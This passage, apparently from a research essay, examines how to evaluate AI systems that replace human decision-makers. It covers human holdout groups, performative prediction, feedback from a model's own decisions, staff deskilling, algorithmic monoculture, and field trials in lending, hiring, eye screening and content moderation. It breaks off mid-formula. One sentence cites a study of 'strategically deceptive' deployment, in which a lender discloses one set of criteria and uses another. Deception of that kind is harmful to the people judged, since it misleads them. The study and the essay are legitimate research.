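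Examining the software also requires access. Kim and Eisler accept that few lawsuits over algorithmic disparities have succeeded, and attribute this to missing information. Applicants often do not know that an algorithm rejected them, and they see only their own result. Kim and Eisler recommend allowing testers to submit fictitious applications, making organisations report outcomes by group, and giving regulators the right to aggregate results. Without such measures, mainly the organisation that owns the software can examine it easily. Even the owner can rerun an old decision only if it kept the exact version of the software and all the inputs.

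### Keeping some decisions with humans

The most direct way to keep a comparator is a human holdout, in which humans continue to decide a randomly chosen share of cases after a system takes over the rest. If officers decide a random 5 per cent of claims, P(*W* = 1 | *X* = *x*) is 0.05 for every kind of claimant, so overlap between human and machine decisions holds by design. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* recommends the same remedy for software releases, where a random fraction of the changes that the automated test would approve should go through a full experiment.

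Suppose the agency reviews 100,000 existing claims a year and assigns 5,000 of them to officers. It records how many claimants lose a benefit and regain it within six months, which often means that the original decision was wrong. This happens to 5 per cent of the claimants whose cases officers decided and 4 per cent of the others. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 5,000 + 0.04 × 0.96 / 95,000) ≈ 0.0031.

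Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 per cent margin of about 0.6 percentage points. The software's advantage is therefore 1 point, plus or minus 0.6, and chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the 5,000 claims in the holdout, so adding more machine decisions would hardly reduce it.

The result is much less useful for smaller groups. Suppose 2 per cent of claimants have a rare illness. The holdout contains only 100 of them, and the software decides the other 1,900 cases. With the same rates of loss, the margin of error is about 4.4 percentage points. If the software wrongly took benefits from 8 per cent of these claimants, compared with 5 per cent under officers, 57 more people a year would lose their income for a time, and the agency would probably not detect the difference.

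| Claims decided by officers | Margin for all claimants | Margin for a group of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.6 points | 4.4 points |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 3.2 points |
| 50,000 | 0.3 points | 1.8 points |

Even if officers decided half of all claims, the margin for the small group would be 1.8 points. The agency could assign more of the group to officers without enlarging the rest of the holdout, but the group has only 2,000 claimants a year. Combining five years of data from the original holdout would reduce the margin to about 2 points, as long as the software and the rules stayed much the same throughout.

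The margin of 0.6 points is also correct only if the claims are independent. Claims decided by the same officer are not, because an officer who misreads a rule will get many of them wrong. At 200 claims each, the holdout takes 25 officers. Even a correlation of 0.01 between the outcomes of claims with the same officer would raise the margin to about 1.1 points, and the apparent advantage of 1 point could then be due to chance. Spreading the 5,000 claims among more officers would reduce the margin, but this is practical only if the officers have other work for the rest of the week.

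The agency has to choose the 5,000 claims for officers before the software decides anything, so that officers do not get only the difficult ones. It should also run the software on those claims and hide the results from the officers, which gives it two decisions on each claim. If the decisions differ on 400 claims, specialists can study those files closely without reading the other 4,600. People who hear appeals should not know whether an officer or the software made the original decision, since knowing might make them more or less willing to overturn it.

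A holdout compares the software with the officers who remain, and they may lose skill or change their habits as the office shrinks. It can't recreate the office of 500 people that the agency would have needed to decide all 100,000 claims without the software.

### What a holdout costs, and who pays

If the software really is better by 1 point, about 50 of the 5,000 claimants in the holdout will lose and regain a benefit each year that they would have kept under the software. They go through this so that the agency can check on the software for everyone else. But if an update made the software 1 point worse than officers, it would affect about 950 of the other 95,000 claimants, and without a holdout the agency might never find out.

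Medical researchers have thought about this trade-off most, usually for models that advise doctors. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors prescribe aspirin to women with high scores, and fewer of them become ill. If the developers then update the score with those women's records, it will underestimate the risk for similar women. Updating it with records from a holdout set of patients who were not given scores avoids this, but those patients go without a useful warning.

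Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that in many circumstances it is unethical not to have a holdout, because the alternatives spread inaccurate predictions through the whole population. Under their assumptions, the total cost of the holdout approach can grow in proportion to *N*^(2/3), where *N* is the number of patients. Eight times as many patients would then mean only four times the total cost, so a holdout is easier to justify in a large service than in a small one. Their calculation is for keeping a model accurate, so an agency that wants to compare officers with software would have to calculate the best holdout size separately, though it has similar reasons to limit that size.

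Chislett and colleagues are more cautious, and judge each case by what happens to the people held out. They consider a holdout defensible for a Scottish model that predicts emergency admissions over the next year, because the harm from a missing score is likely to be small and slow. They reject one for a hospital system that updates its prediction of sepsis every 15 minutes, because a patient without an alert could die. Consent would not change their view, because patients that ill cannot give it freely. They also doubt that the usual justification for randomised trials, real uncertainty about which treatment is better, applies once a model has proved useful.

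In a benefits office, by contrast, claimants in a human holdout get the service that everyone got until December, and many may prefer it. At the start, nobody knows whether the software is better, so the usual justification for a trial applies. That justification weakens if the software does better year after year. Urgent claims are the hardest case. If the software can approve an emergency payment in a minute and an officer needs a week, the agency may have to leave those claims out of the holdout, but then it will have no human decisions to compare with the software's for some of the people who most need the money.

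Asking for volunteers would bias the comparison, because people who choose a human officer may have more complicated claims or less trust in the agency. Chislett and colleagues make the same objection to volunteer holdouts in medicine, and add that groups who volunteer more often would bear more of any harm. The agency can let claimants ask for a different decision-maker after random assignment if it still counts them in their original group, but the estimated effect will be closer to zero if many switch.

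Keeping a few whole offices under human control would be easier and would avoid treating claimants in the same town differently. But it would treat claimants in different towns differently, and the result would be less precise. The agency would also have to choose the offices at random. If it picked those where staff had resisted the software, it would be comparing places as well as decision-makers.

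The agency has to pay for 25 officers, their training and their managers, which reduces the savings that probably led it to buy the software, so it will be tempted to end the holdout after one good year. But the first year's result would not apply to a new version of the software or a change in the rules in the third year. Cutting the holdout to 1,000 claims a year would reduce the number of officers needed from 25 to 5. The margin of error would then be at least 1.4 points, which is small enough to detect a serious failure but too large to detect the 1-point difference in the example.

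## Effects that build up over time, and the shortage of long studies

A year of holdout data shows how officers and software compared in that year. Some effects of replacement take longer to appear, because they depend on how claimants, staff, suppliers and other institutions behave after getting used to the software. A six-month trial at an agency could find no difference even if there will be a large one three years later.

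### Claimants adapt to the software

Suppose the agency's software pays claimants who send two hospital letters and refuses those who send one. In the first year, 500 people send two letters, and 400 of them are entitled to the benefit. Another 500 send one letter, and 200 of them are entitled. Advice charities notice the pattern and tell people to get a second letter. By the third year, half of the people who would have sent one letter send two, and they are as likely to be entitled as the half who still send one.

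| | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants who send two letters | 500 | 750 |
| Share of them entitled | 80% | 67% |
| Wrongful payments | 100 | 250 |
| Wrongful refusals | 200 | 100 |

The software is the same, but it now makes 350 errors instead of 300. The adaptation may still be a good thing, because if a wrongful refusal does three times as much harm as a wrongful payment, the total harm falls from the equivalent of 700 wrongful payments to 550. It doesn't help the 100 entitled claimants who still send one letter, perhaps because they never spoke to a charity.

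Researchers call it "performative prediction" when making a prediction can change what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a navigation app that recommends the fastest route to so many drivers that the route becomes congested. Those drivers aren't trying to manipulate the app, but borrowers may rearrange their finances specifically to improve a credit score. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) considers a worse case, in which a lender discloses one set of criteria and uses another. People might then change jobs or move house to meet a standard that the lender doesn't apply, and an evaluator who checked only the accuracy of the loan decisions would miss that harm.

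The mathematics shows why a test on old records isn't enough. Let *θ* stand for the model's settings, *z* for a case, and *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*) for the loss when the model handles that case. Let *D*(*θ*) be the mix of cases that arises once the model is in use. The performative risk, a measure that *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes, is

PR(*θ*) = the average of *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*) over cases *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*).

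The model's settings determine both how it handles a case and which cases it will receive. When the agency tests its software on last year's claims, it uses the mix of cases that arose when officers made the decisions, which differs from the mix that will arise under the software.

A randomised trial can also delay the adaptation it would need to measure. If claimants have an even chance of having an officer decide their claim, they have less reason to learn what the software rewards, and charities have fewer of its decisions to learn from. People may start to adapt only after the trial ends and the agency moves every claim to the software. Claimants also learn what officers like, but officers differ, and one may question why all the claimants have suddenly started including a second letter.

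### Software that learns from its own decisions

When the mix of cases changes, developers usually retrain the model on newer data. Once the model has replaced human decision-makers, those data consist largely of its own decisions and their consequences.

Suppose 1,000 seasonal workers claim the benefit and 400 of them are entitled to it. The first version of the software estimates each worker's probability of entitlement at 0.2. The agency's threshold for paying is 0.25, so the software rejects all 1,000 claims. Appeals are slow and confusing, and only 40 of the 400 appeal and win. The agency then trains a second version on its records, which now list 40 of the 1,000 workers as entitled. The second version estimates the probability at 0.04.

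The true figure was still 0.4, so the agency should have paid. According to its records, refusing all 1,000 was right in 96 per cent of cases, but it was actually right in only 60 per cent. An auditor who used the same records would find the second version's estimates accurate. Officers would probably have paid at least some of these workers, and those awards would have kept evidence of entitlement in the data. A trial of the first version alone could have counted the wrongful refusals if researchers had re-examined the files, but it could not have shown that the next version's estimates would be even less accurate.

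Feedback can also make a good prediction look bad, as in the pre-eclampsia example, where successful treatment made high-risk women look safe in the records. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) analyse both self-negating predictions like this one and self-fulfilling ones, using data on job training that officials assigned with the help of predictions to illustrate their results. In their worst case, the people already in the data behave as the model predicted while the wider population does the opposite. An agency that checked its software only on existing claimants could then trust predictions that would be wrong for everyone who applied next. Rodemann and colleagues also prove a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it, so an owner may learn less from a system that decides every case than from one that only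 advises on a few.

### Staff lose their skills or leave

When software takes over a task, the people who used to do it stop practising. In *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025) distinguish deskilling, the loss of a skill someone already had, from upskilling inhibition, the loss of the chance to acquire one, which mainly affects trainees. In the benefits office, an experienced officer might forget how to read a complicated medical file, while a new officer who never handled simple claims would not learn how to read one.

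*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) shows how the first of these might begin. The study followed an AI system for planning radiation treatment through its first 12 months of routine use at a North American hospital group with five sites. The system drafts a plan for how much radiation to deliver and where, and clinicians review and adjust it. The 42 participants were 15 radiation oncologists, 12 medical physicists, 7 dosimetrists (who design the treatment plans) and 8 administrators. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and observed 52 sessions in which people talked through their work as they did it.

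The system was a success by the hospital's own measures, with planning 15 per cent faster and the plans slightly better. But after a few months a senior oncologist told the researchers, "My intuition is rusting." The oncologist used to sense at once when something was wrong with a complicated plan, and now did so less often. Ehsan and colleagues call this gradual dulling of expert judgement "intuition rust". They also watched a dosimetrist who would normally have made three or four plans by hand stop at one or two after seeing the AI's version. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand. When the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan without the AI, they took longer than before.

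This is useful evidence of what to look for, but not of how common or large the problem is. The study relied mostly on what participants noticed about themselves, and it had no comparison group of similar clinicians working without the AI. The researchers also did not report timing manual planning before the launch, so the slowdown can't be quantified. One participant made at least one plan a week without the AI to stay in practice. If the hospital had asked everyone to do this from the first week, and had timed and scored the results, it would have had a year-long record of their skill with little extra work.

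The rest of the evidence on lost medical skills is thinner. The systematic part of Natali and colleagues' review covers 22 sources, of which six are interview studies and the others are reviews, essays and opinion pieces. Natali and colleagues conclude that systematic evidence is lacking on how, when and for whom deskilling occurs, and they call for longitudinal studies. Some measurements do exist. For example, Ehsan and colleagues cite research that found endoscopists getting worse at working without AI.

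All these clinicians still worked with AI and could overrule it. If an agency's officers stop deciding claims altogether, they will get even less practice and may lose their skills faster. But the agency will have less chance to notice, because nobody will be deciding claims by hand. Researchers have looked for skill loss mainly among people who still get some practice, so there is less evidence about full replacement, where skills may fade faster.

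### When the comparison group gets worse

Skill loss can also distort the comparison between officers and software. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four effects that a trial of AI advice could measure. In such a trial, an agency might randomly assign its officers to groups and check their decisions in the twelfth month.

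| Officers' access to the software's advice | Correct decisions in month 12 |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 85% |
| Get it for the first time that month | 90% |
| Have had it all year | 88% |
| Had it until then and lose it that month | 80% |

The immediate effect is 90 − 85 = 5 percentage points. The habituation effect, which is the change due to repeated use, is 88 − 90 = −2. Together they make up the global effect of 3 points, the only one most trials try to estimate. The skilling effect, which compares officers who have just lost the advice with officers who never had it, is 80 − 85 = −5. A trial that reported only the 3-point gain would be correct, but the agency would not know that its officers had become worse at deciding alone.

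Now suppose the software alone is right on 83 per cent of claims. If the agency hands the decisions to the software after a year of advice and keeps some of the same officers as a holdout, the software will beat them by 3 points, though it would have lost by 2 points to the officers who never used it. Comparing the software with the holdout would show whether the agency should take the work back tomorrow, but it would be misleading about whether the agency should have automated in the first place.

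To estimate all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial. Some decision-makers have the advice throughout, some never have it, some gain it at different times, and some begin with it and lose it at different times. With 12 time points, this makes 24 groups, so the trial needs at least 24 decision-makers, and many more for precise results.

Randomising claim by claim is cheaper, but it gives officers less exposure to the software than normal use would. Suppose that long use makes officers 10 percentage points more likely to follow the software, which is right 90 per cent of the time. Under one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, a long trial with advice on a random half of claims would understate the benefit by 4 percentage points, because officers would develop only half of that extra reliance. If officers instead learned to ignore the advice after seeing it fail,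 the trial would overstate the benefit. The direction of the error therefore depends on how officers respond to long use, which the trial was not designed to measure.

None of these designs helps if the staff leave. Suppose the agency stops hiring and 15 per cent of its 500 officers leave each year. After five years it will have about 220, and those who stayed may differ from those who left. If the best officers leave first, the software will look better in the comparison even if nobody's skills have declined.

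### The software changes during the study

A supplier may update its model several times during a long study. In the earlier example, a holdout of 5,000 claims a year gave a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points. If the supplier updates the software every four months, officers decide only about 1,670 claims per version. The margin for a single version is then about 1.1 points, too wide to detect the 1-point advantage in that example. Pooling the versions gives a more precise average, but that average may not describe any version claimants actually encountered, and it could hide a bad update.

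The agency can avoid some of this trouble by deciding in advance what it is evaluating. To judge a particular version, it has to freeze that version or analyse each one separately. If it is deciding whether to rely on the supplier at all, it can reasonably study the versions together, because the updates are part of what it is buying. In either case it should log which version decided each claim. It could also run an old version on new claims without acting on the results, which would show how much of a change in refusals came from an update rather than from the claims themselves.

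The hospital study had a version of this problem because its tool changed during the year. When clinicians said they accepted suggestions without understanding them, the researchers added a feature that recorded who had made earlier decisions on a plan, when and why. This was a sensible response to a problem in cancer care, but it means the year's results do not show the effects of a single, fixed tool. Language models make the problem worse. Wang and Baiocchi assume that the algorithm stays fixed throughout a trial, and acknowledge that language models break this assumption because the models' behaviour can change as they accumulate context about a user.

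### One model, many rejections

An agency can study its own software for years and still miss an effect that arises only when other institutions use the same software. Researchers call this shared use algorithmic monoculture. Suppose three lenders each refuse 20 per cent of applicants. If their decisions were independent, 0.8 per cent of people who applied to all three would get no loan. If all three used the same model and threshold, the figure would be 20 per cent. Each lender's refusal rate would be the same in both cases, so none of them could detect the difference from its own records.

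*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play a set of online games. Its models recommended against 42 per cent of applicants to the average position, and a human was unlikely to consider an applicant with a low score. This is close to substitutive AI at the first stage of hiring, although each employer chose how to use the scores.

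Among people who applied to ten positions, the models recommended rejecting 4 per cent from all ten. If every position had rejected 42 per cent of applicants independently, the share would have been about 0.02 per cent. That calculation is too simple, because some positions are much harder to get than others, but Bommasani and colleagues also found that more applicants were rejected from every position than chance would produce. They then analysed an earlier experiment in which researchers had sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies, and found almost exactly the pattern of rejections that independent decisions would produce.

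Because pymetrics stored the results of its games and reused them when a person applied to another of its clients within 330 days, one bad performance could hurt someone's applications to all the clients they applied to in that time. The researchers also ran every applicant through every model and found that each would have been recommended by at least one. But applicants would have had to send 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

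Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that employers sharing an algorithm need not leave more people without work. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will be jobless whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety. Even if every employer ranks the candidates the same way, once the top candidate takes a job, the runner-up becomes the favourite for the next. They also think, like Kim and Eisler, that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect.

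This reply is strong for jobs, as long as the number of vacancies is fixed, but weaker for loans and benefits. A lender may lend to everyone above its threshold, and a disability benefit has no fixed number of places, so refusing one applicant does not mean that another is accepted. Even in hiring, a shared model could leave the number of jobless people unchanged but keep more of them out of work for years, because it keeps rejecting the same people while others move in and out of work. Hedden and Raghavan accept another harm that builds up slowly: a shared algorithm tends to favour familiar kinds of candidate, so employers learn less about the others. Combining many algorithms into one could solve this, but they doubt that it is practical.

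### What the reviews counted

Researchers would need to follow real decisions for years to observe these processes. Several reviews suggest that few have done so, but most of those reviews did not specifically count studies that follow real decisions for years.

| Review | Studies | AI replaced the decision-maker | Real affected people | Repeated measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *In the Shadow of Judgment* | 1,493 articles | No count in the abstract | No count in the abstract | No count in the abstract |
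| Wilhelm and colleagues | 19 | Excluded | All 19 | Not counted |
| Wilson and colleagues | 164 studies of specific algorithms | 9 or 20 | Not counted; 70 in realistic settings | Not counted |
| Wang and Baiocchi | 274 trials | Excluded | Not counted; 68 in real settings | 51 examined changes with repeated use or after-effects |

*In the Shadow of Judgment*, the largest review, covers research on human and AI decision-making from 2016 to 2024. It sorts the roles of AI into eight types and those of humans into six. Its abstract mentions four research gaps but doesn't name them, so we can't tell from the abstract whether long studies of replacement are common or absent.

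Wilhelm, Steckelberg and Rebitschek (2024), in *Benefits and harms associated with the use of AI-related algorithmic decision-making systems*, reviewed studies of healthcare professionals who used AI. They required each study to measure outcomes that matter to patients, such as death, complications or time in hospital, and found only 19, with a median of 243 patients. Twelve reported a benefit, but only eight recorded adverse events. Wilhelm and colleagues observe that many of the studies concentrated on short-term outcomes, but don't say how many. For example, one trial followed readmissions for up to 90 days and another followed asthma attacks for a year, so neither could have detected a harm that took two years to develop.

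*Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination* (Wilson, Natali and colleagues, 2025) covers 405 papers on algorithms for clinical decisions. Of these, 164 evaluated a specific algorithm, 70 of those did so in a realistic setting, and 31 of the 70 were prospective, meaning that they used new cases instead of old records. Those 31 are less than a tenth of the papers, even though the researchers were looking for studies of this kind. Their search was not systematic, so the proportion is only a rough guide. They also classify systems by whether a human controls the decision or merely receives it, and they count nine of the second kind in the text but 20 in the table. One example is an eye-screening system whose operator positions the device and refers the patient if the algorithm's result calls for it. Studies of replacement do exist in medicine, then, but the review does not show how long any of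 them lasted.

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of AI advice published between January 2023 and June 2026. Of these, 51 (19 per cent) examined whether the effect changed with repeated use or persisted after the advice stopped. The median participant made 28 decisions, about seven weeks' work for an officer who handles 200 claims a year. Three-quarters of the trials took place in a laboratory or used hypothetical cases. An AI tool found and screened the trials and extracted the data, which one person checked, so the figures may be slightly off, though probably not by enough to change the overall findings.

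Part of the imbalance comes from how researchers define the subject. Wang and Baiocchi kept only trials in which a human had the final say, and Wilhelm and colleagues excluded automated decisions. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) had already excluded papers on automation. It belongs to an influential kind of survey, one that tries to set out what a whole field should study. These choices were reasonable for reviews of AI support, but someone who reads only such reviews will find no studies of replacement, however many exist elsewhere.

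Two of the studies above partly fill this gap. Ehsan and colleagues studied the same workplace for a year, but humans there still made the decisions. Bommasani and colleagues have four years of data on something close to replacement, and can recognise the same applicant at different employers. However, most applicants appear only once, and the data show what the models recommended, but not who was hired or what happened to those who weren't. A study that combined the two approaches would follow rejected applicants for years and compare them with similar people assessed by human recruiters.

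### Why long studies are rare

Such a study would be expensive, and an organisation can often make it impossible without intending to. The first obstacle is access. Ehsan and colleagues advised clinicians on AI projects for months, with nothing in return, before they had earned enough trust to begin, because many clinicians saw them as representatives of a technology that would replace them. Bommasani and colleagues had an agreement that prevented pymetrics from editing or vetoing their work, but they had to keep company information confidential, and their access to the data ended in December 2025. Anyone who wanted to follow the same applicants further would have to negotiate again.

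Contracts create a related problem. If an agency buys software for two years and then changes supplier, a five-year study can't follow that software past the second year. The old supplier may also keep the model and the logs. Suppliers can also be sold, as pymetrics was in August 2022, a few months before the hiring data end. An agency can deal with much of this by requiring in the contract that the supplier preserve each version and hand over the records, but it has little bargaining power once the software is running.

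Many evaluations fail because nobody records a baseline before the launch. If researchers find in the second year that 12 per cent of claimants are behind with the rent, they cannot tell whether the figure has risen unless the agency also asked about rent when officers still made the decisions. Researchers can sometimes reconstruct a baseline from tax or court records, but not for things that no office recorded, such as how many people gave up halfway through a claim or how often officers were right.

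Staff cuts make even a good baseline hard to use. An agency often buys software to save money, so it may close its telephone line in the same month that the software replaces its officers. If arrears then rise from 9 to 12 per cent, the software may have refused the wrong people, or people may have been unable to find out how to appeal. Because both changes happened at once, the agency cannot separate their effects by collecting more data later. It could have measured each effect by first closing the line in only half of its areas, chosen at random.

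Organisations also have legal reasons to avoid close scrutiny. Under the American "four-fifths rule", regulators may investigate if a group's selection rate is less than 80 per cent of the most selected group's and the difference is statistically significant. Across the pymetrics data, the models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. The company's own researchers had reported a similar overall result. But the rule applies to individual jobs, and when Bommasani and colleagues tested each job separately, about 11 per cent of the 772 positions with enough data failed for Black applicants. A company that shares its records therefore risks providing evidence for a lawsuit even if its overall average passes, and the risk grows with every year of data it shares.

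### Whether replacement is too recent to study

Some of the shortage exists because many current systems are new. An agency that first let a language model decide claims in 2026 cannot have five-year results, and it would be unfair to treat their absence as a sign of neglect. Newness doesn't explain the shortage for older systems, such as the hiring models that pymetrics was running in 2018 or the automated benefit decisions that some governments have made for years.

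The agency's use of the software is too recent for five-year results, but it could already have prepared to collect them. It could have recorded a baseline, assigned some claims to officers at random, saved each version of the software and arranged to link claimants to later records of income and housing. If it did those things in 2026, the five-year results will arrive in 2031. Otherwise, researchers will face the same shortage of long studies in 2031, even though enough time will have passed to carry them out.

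Long studies are still needed to measure lasting effects on people and offices, despite the more serious objection that AI improves so quickly that any five-year result will describe an obsolete model. That objection is largely right for estimates of accuracy, where short, repeated tests of each version are more useful. But releasing a better model does not give a family back the home it lost after a wrongful refusal, or bring back officers who have left. To learn about those effects, researchers have to follow the people and the office, whichever version is running.

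Evaluators also can't simply extend a short trend. Wang and Baiocchi chose not to estimate effects in the very long run because doing so usually requires strong assumptions or extremely large datasets. If officers' unaided accuracy falls from 85 to 80 per cent in the first year, that year's data can't show whether it will stay at 80 or could reach 65 by the end of the fourth.

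## Studies in which AI took the decision

Despite these obstacles, some organisations have let AI decide real cases while keeping a comparison group. The longest-running example comes from car lending.

### Car loans

Americans who buy a car on credit often apply through the dealer, who sends the application to several lenders and picks among their bids. At one large lender, a human underwriter used to read each application, accept or refuse it, and set the interest rate for the bid. In 2013 the lender launched a system that did all of this without an underwriter, and randomly assigned half of the applications to it. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) analyses the results. The random assignment covered about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships, and about 140,000 of the applications became loans.

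The system was simple by current standards. It used a regression equation to estimate the risk of default from the borrower's details, as Jansen and colleagues explain in an online appendix. Human underwriters followed a guideline that sorted borrowers into risk tiers, each with its own interest rate.

Loans from human underwriters earned the lender a profit of 26.4 per cent of the money it put in. The machine's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, a relative gain of 10.2 per cent. Their interest rates were 0.44 points higher, yet borrowers defaulted less often, by 1.6 points from a base of about 23.5 per cent. The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that people and machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did worse on risky and complex ones. An agency that lets software settle simple cases and leaves the hard ones to staff is assuming the opposite,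 that people do better on hard cases.

This trial resembles a human holdout, except that people kept half of the cases instead of a small share. It answers the lender's question well, but the 1.6-point difference in defaults is between two loan books and doesn't show how much less likely a given borrower would have been to default if the machine had handled the application. The lottery made the two groups of applications alike, but not the resulting loans. Only about 7 per cent of applications became loans, because underwriters refused some and lost the bidding on others, and a lender that charges less interest wins different customers.

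Jansen and colleagues also estimated some of the profit, because about 58,000 of the loans were still running when the data ended in July 2019. The estimates probably matter little, since the machine's advantage was 2.5 points among the roughly 18,900 loans old enough to have run their full term.

The underwriters' incentives matter more. For high-risk borrowers, the lender restricted loans above 125 per cent of the car's value. Human-underwritten loans clustered just below that limit, and those borrowers were riskier than others. In that group, the machine's loans were 8 percentage points less likely to default within three years. Jansen and colleagues suggest that underwriters bid just inside the rules to win auctions. The lender might therefore have achieved part of the gain by paying its underwriters differently. The lender also had no group in which underwriters saw the machine's recommendation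 and then decided, although the slides cite earlier research in which human discretion improved slightly on machine recommendations.

It is unclear whether borrowers were better off overall. On a debt of $15,000, the extra interest comes to about $66 in the first year, but some borrowers avoided a default, which can cost them the car. Jansen and colleagues did not see the refused applications, so they can't tell whether the machine rejected people who would have repaid, or whether those people found a car some other way.

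The records also stop before the COVID-19 pandemic. A trial in a stable economy, even one that lasts for years, may not show how the same equation performs when borrowers' incomes no longer follow the patterns in its data.

### Job interviews

Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2025) tested replacing human interviewers with an AI voice agent at PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm. Recruiters there had previously interviewed applicants and then decided whom to hire. In the study, recruiters still assessed every interview, along with a standardised test, and made the hiring decision. The jobs were entry-level customer-service posts in the Philippines (ERE, *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study*, 2025). Of 70,884 applications, 67,056 were eligible and were randomly assigned to a human interviewer, the AI or a choice between them (*From Matching Models to Recruiting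 Agents*, a 2026 review of AI in recruitment). The main results compare the 53,660 applications assigned directly to the AI or to a human.

Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 per cent more likely to get an offer than those interviewed by a human, 18 per cent more likely to start a job and 17 per cent more likely to be in that job after 30 days. Professional recruiters had predicted the opposite. The retention figure counts all applicants, including those who never got a job. Among people who started work, those the AI had interviewed were about as likely to last a month as the others (1.17 / 1.18 ≈ 0.99). The AI interviews therefore led to more hires with about the same retention, which is a good result because a firm that hires more people might expect the extra ones to leave sooner.

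In the July 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel describe AI interviewers as "information-collection technologies", which places them at the first of Parasuraman and colleagues' stages. Recruiters could no longer choose the questions or follow up a vague answer. The trial is strong evidence that AI can replace people at that one stage. It doesn't show what would happen if the AI also decided whom to hire, because recruiters still made that decision.

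When AI conducted job interviews, some of the work shifted to the recruiters who reviewed them. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review the notes from AI interviews, and that technical faults disrupted roughly 7 per cent of those interviews. Nearly four in five applicants who had the choice still picked the AI.

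Hedden and Raghavan's point about a fixed number of vacancies applies here too. If the firm had exactly 100 jobs for two equal groups of applicants, and 53 went to the AI's group and 47 to the other, the first group's success rate would be 13 per cent higher, but the AI would not have increased the number of people hired. The 30-day follow-up is also short for a question about careers, and it covers only the people who were hired, so finding out what the other applicants did next would require a separate study.

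### Eye screening for young people with diabetes

Diabetes can damage the retina, and early treatment often prevents blindness, so patients need regular eye exams. An eye doctor normally does these at a separate appointment, which many patients miss. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa et al., 2024) reports the ACCESS trial, which tested a system that makes the diagnosis itself. Someone photographs the patient's retina at the diabetes clinic, and the software reports whether disease is present, with no clinician checking the result before the patient hears it.

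Wolf and colleagues randomly assigned 164 patients aged 8 to 21 to either an AI exam on the spot (81 patients) or a referral to an eye doctor with a scripted explanation of why the exam matters (83 patients). Within six months, all 81 patients in the AI group had completed an exam, compared with 18 of 82 (22 per cent) in the referral group. The referral group's total excludes one patient who had joined another eye study by mistake.

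Most of the 78-percentage-point gap probably comes from where and when the exam took place. The AI group only had to sit in front of a camera during a visit they were already making. A clinic could also take the photographs at that visit and send them to a human reader instead of an AI. Wolf and colleagues considered using this as the comparison but chose exams by an eye doctor because they are the standard of care. They recommend that future studies compare AI with human readers.

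A trial in Rwanda, described in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, came closer to letting AI take the decision. In it, 275 patients whose photographs the AI had marked for referral either were told immediately or waited for a human to grade the images. Of those told immediately, 51.5 per cent went to the referral appointment, compared with 39.6 per cent of those who waited. This is a useful gain, but again it may be due more to the speed of the result than to the quality of the AI's reading.

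In ACCESS, a retina specialist reviewed the images and estimated that the software detected 100 per cent of the patients with disease and correctly cleared 78.9 per cent of those without it. The software reported disease in 25 patients, and together these figures imply that about 10 of them had the disease and the other 15 or so were false alarms. Detecting all 10 is weak evidence that the software misses no cases, because a system that misses a quarter of cases would still detect all 10 about 6 per cent of the time.

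Wolf and colleagues also report that 64 per cent of patients with a positive result (16 of 25) went on to see an eye doctor, compared with 22 per cent of the referral group (18 of 82). About the same number of people therefore saw an eye doctor in each group. But none of the 18 in the referral group had the disease, although chance should have put about as many sick patients in that group as in the other. The patients the software sent to specialists were much more likely to need them, which is a better argument for the software than the 64 per cent.

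Diabetes damages eyesight over years, but the trial lasted six months. Research on follow-up after AI screening has also focused on attendance. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a systematic review, found six publications on whether patients kept their next appointment. Attendance is necessary to save a patient's sight, but a patient can attend and then miss the treatment.

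### Comments just above and below a removal score

Facebook uses software as well as human moderators to remove comments that break its rules. For its policy on violence and incitement, a classifier gives each comment a score between 0 and 1. The software hides a comment if its score is above one threshold, and deletes it and warns its author if the score is above a higher one.

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) examines how deleting comments changes people's later behaviour. It compares comments that scored just above the deletion threshold with comments that scored just below it, using data on 412 million comments by adults in the United States between June and August 2022. A randomised trial would have meant leaving some threats in place on purpose. Some research on human moderators had used the unpredictable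 delay before a moderator acts as a natural experiment, but this was not possible with automated moderation because software acts at once.

At this threshold, the chance of deletion jumps without going from 0 to 1. Users can report a comment that scored too low, and other systems can spare one that scored high enough. Researchers call this a fuzzy regression discontinuity design. Let *Y* be the average number of the author's later comments that Facebook hid or deleted, and *D* the share of these borderline comments that it deleted. The effect of a deletion is

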